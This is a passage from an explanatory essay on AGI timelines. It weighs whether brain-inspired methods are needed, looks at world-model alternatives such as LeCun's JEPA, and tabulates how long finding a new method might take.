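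Byrnes doubts that language models will lead to AGI, so he accepts much of the premise that the missing abilities depend on principles of the brain. But he thinks the learning algorithm may be fairly simple. In the 2025 essay *Foom & Doom*, he says a small group could plausibly find that algorithm, and that AI could plausibly then advance very suddenly. So someone can believe that AGI must resemble the brain and still expect it to arrive with little warning.

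The evidence differs for the claims that brain research is useful, sufficient or necessary for AGI. It has clearly been useful, most directly when studies of the visual system inspired convolutional networks, an early success in image recognition. A joint science of brain and behaviour might not be sufficient, because engineers would still have to turn the theory into a machine and give it enough experience to become competent. To show that such a science is necessary, someone would have to rule out every other way of producing some essential ability.

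Continual learning is the best candidate for an ability that must wait for neuroscience and behavioural science, because today's workarounds don't fully replace it. But their failure so far is weak evidence that only a joint science can do better. Someone could have made the same argument about learning an unfamiliar game when the record on ARC-AGI-3 was 1.5%.

### How long a new method would take to find

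Several companies are looking for alternatives to language models without waiting for neuroscience. Yann LeCun's AMI Labs is working on world models, systems that predict how their actions will change their surroundings. LeCun's design, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture, compresses its input into an abstract description and predicts that description instead of every word or pixel. To predict where a ball will land, for example, it doesn't need to predict the position of every blade of grass. A robot using one version learned to move objects it had never seen. Google DeepMind also announced work on world models in 2025, and other start-ups are focusing on reinforcement learning.

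LeCun's ideas are loosely inspired by the brain but don't depend on a finished theory of it. Transformer notes that language models may still reach AGI before any of the alternatives are ready.

If AGI needs a new method, the delay depends on how often researchers find major new methods and how likely each one is to be enough. Karpathy's two or three "seismic shifts" in 15 years amount to about one every six years. The table assumes that such shifts keep arriving at random at this average rate and that each has the same chance of supplying what is missing. The last column shows the result if AI doubled the rate.

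| Chance that a shift is enough | Median wait at the past pace | Median wait at double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 8 years | 4 years |
| 20% | 21 years | 10 years |
| 10% | 42 years | 21 years |

A wait of decades is plausible if most breakthroughs don't solve the problem, but not if about half of them do. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled concerns well-specified tasks, so it may not apply to finding new methods.

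A good idea can take a long time to pay off. Frank Rosenblatt designed the perceptron, an ancestor of today's neural networks, in the late 1950s, but by 1971 most of the field preferred hand-written rules. Decades also passed between the discovery of how the visual system is organised and the widespread use of convolutional networks. Much of the delay came from a shortage of computing power and data. Both are far more plentiful now, so developers could test a new method at scale much sooner. Continual learning may be an exception, because the most direct way to test whether a system can learn on the job for a year is to let it work for a year.
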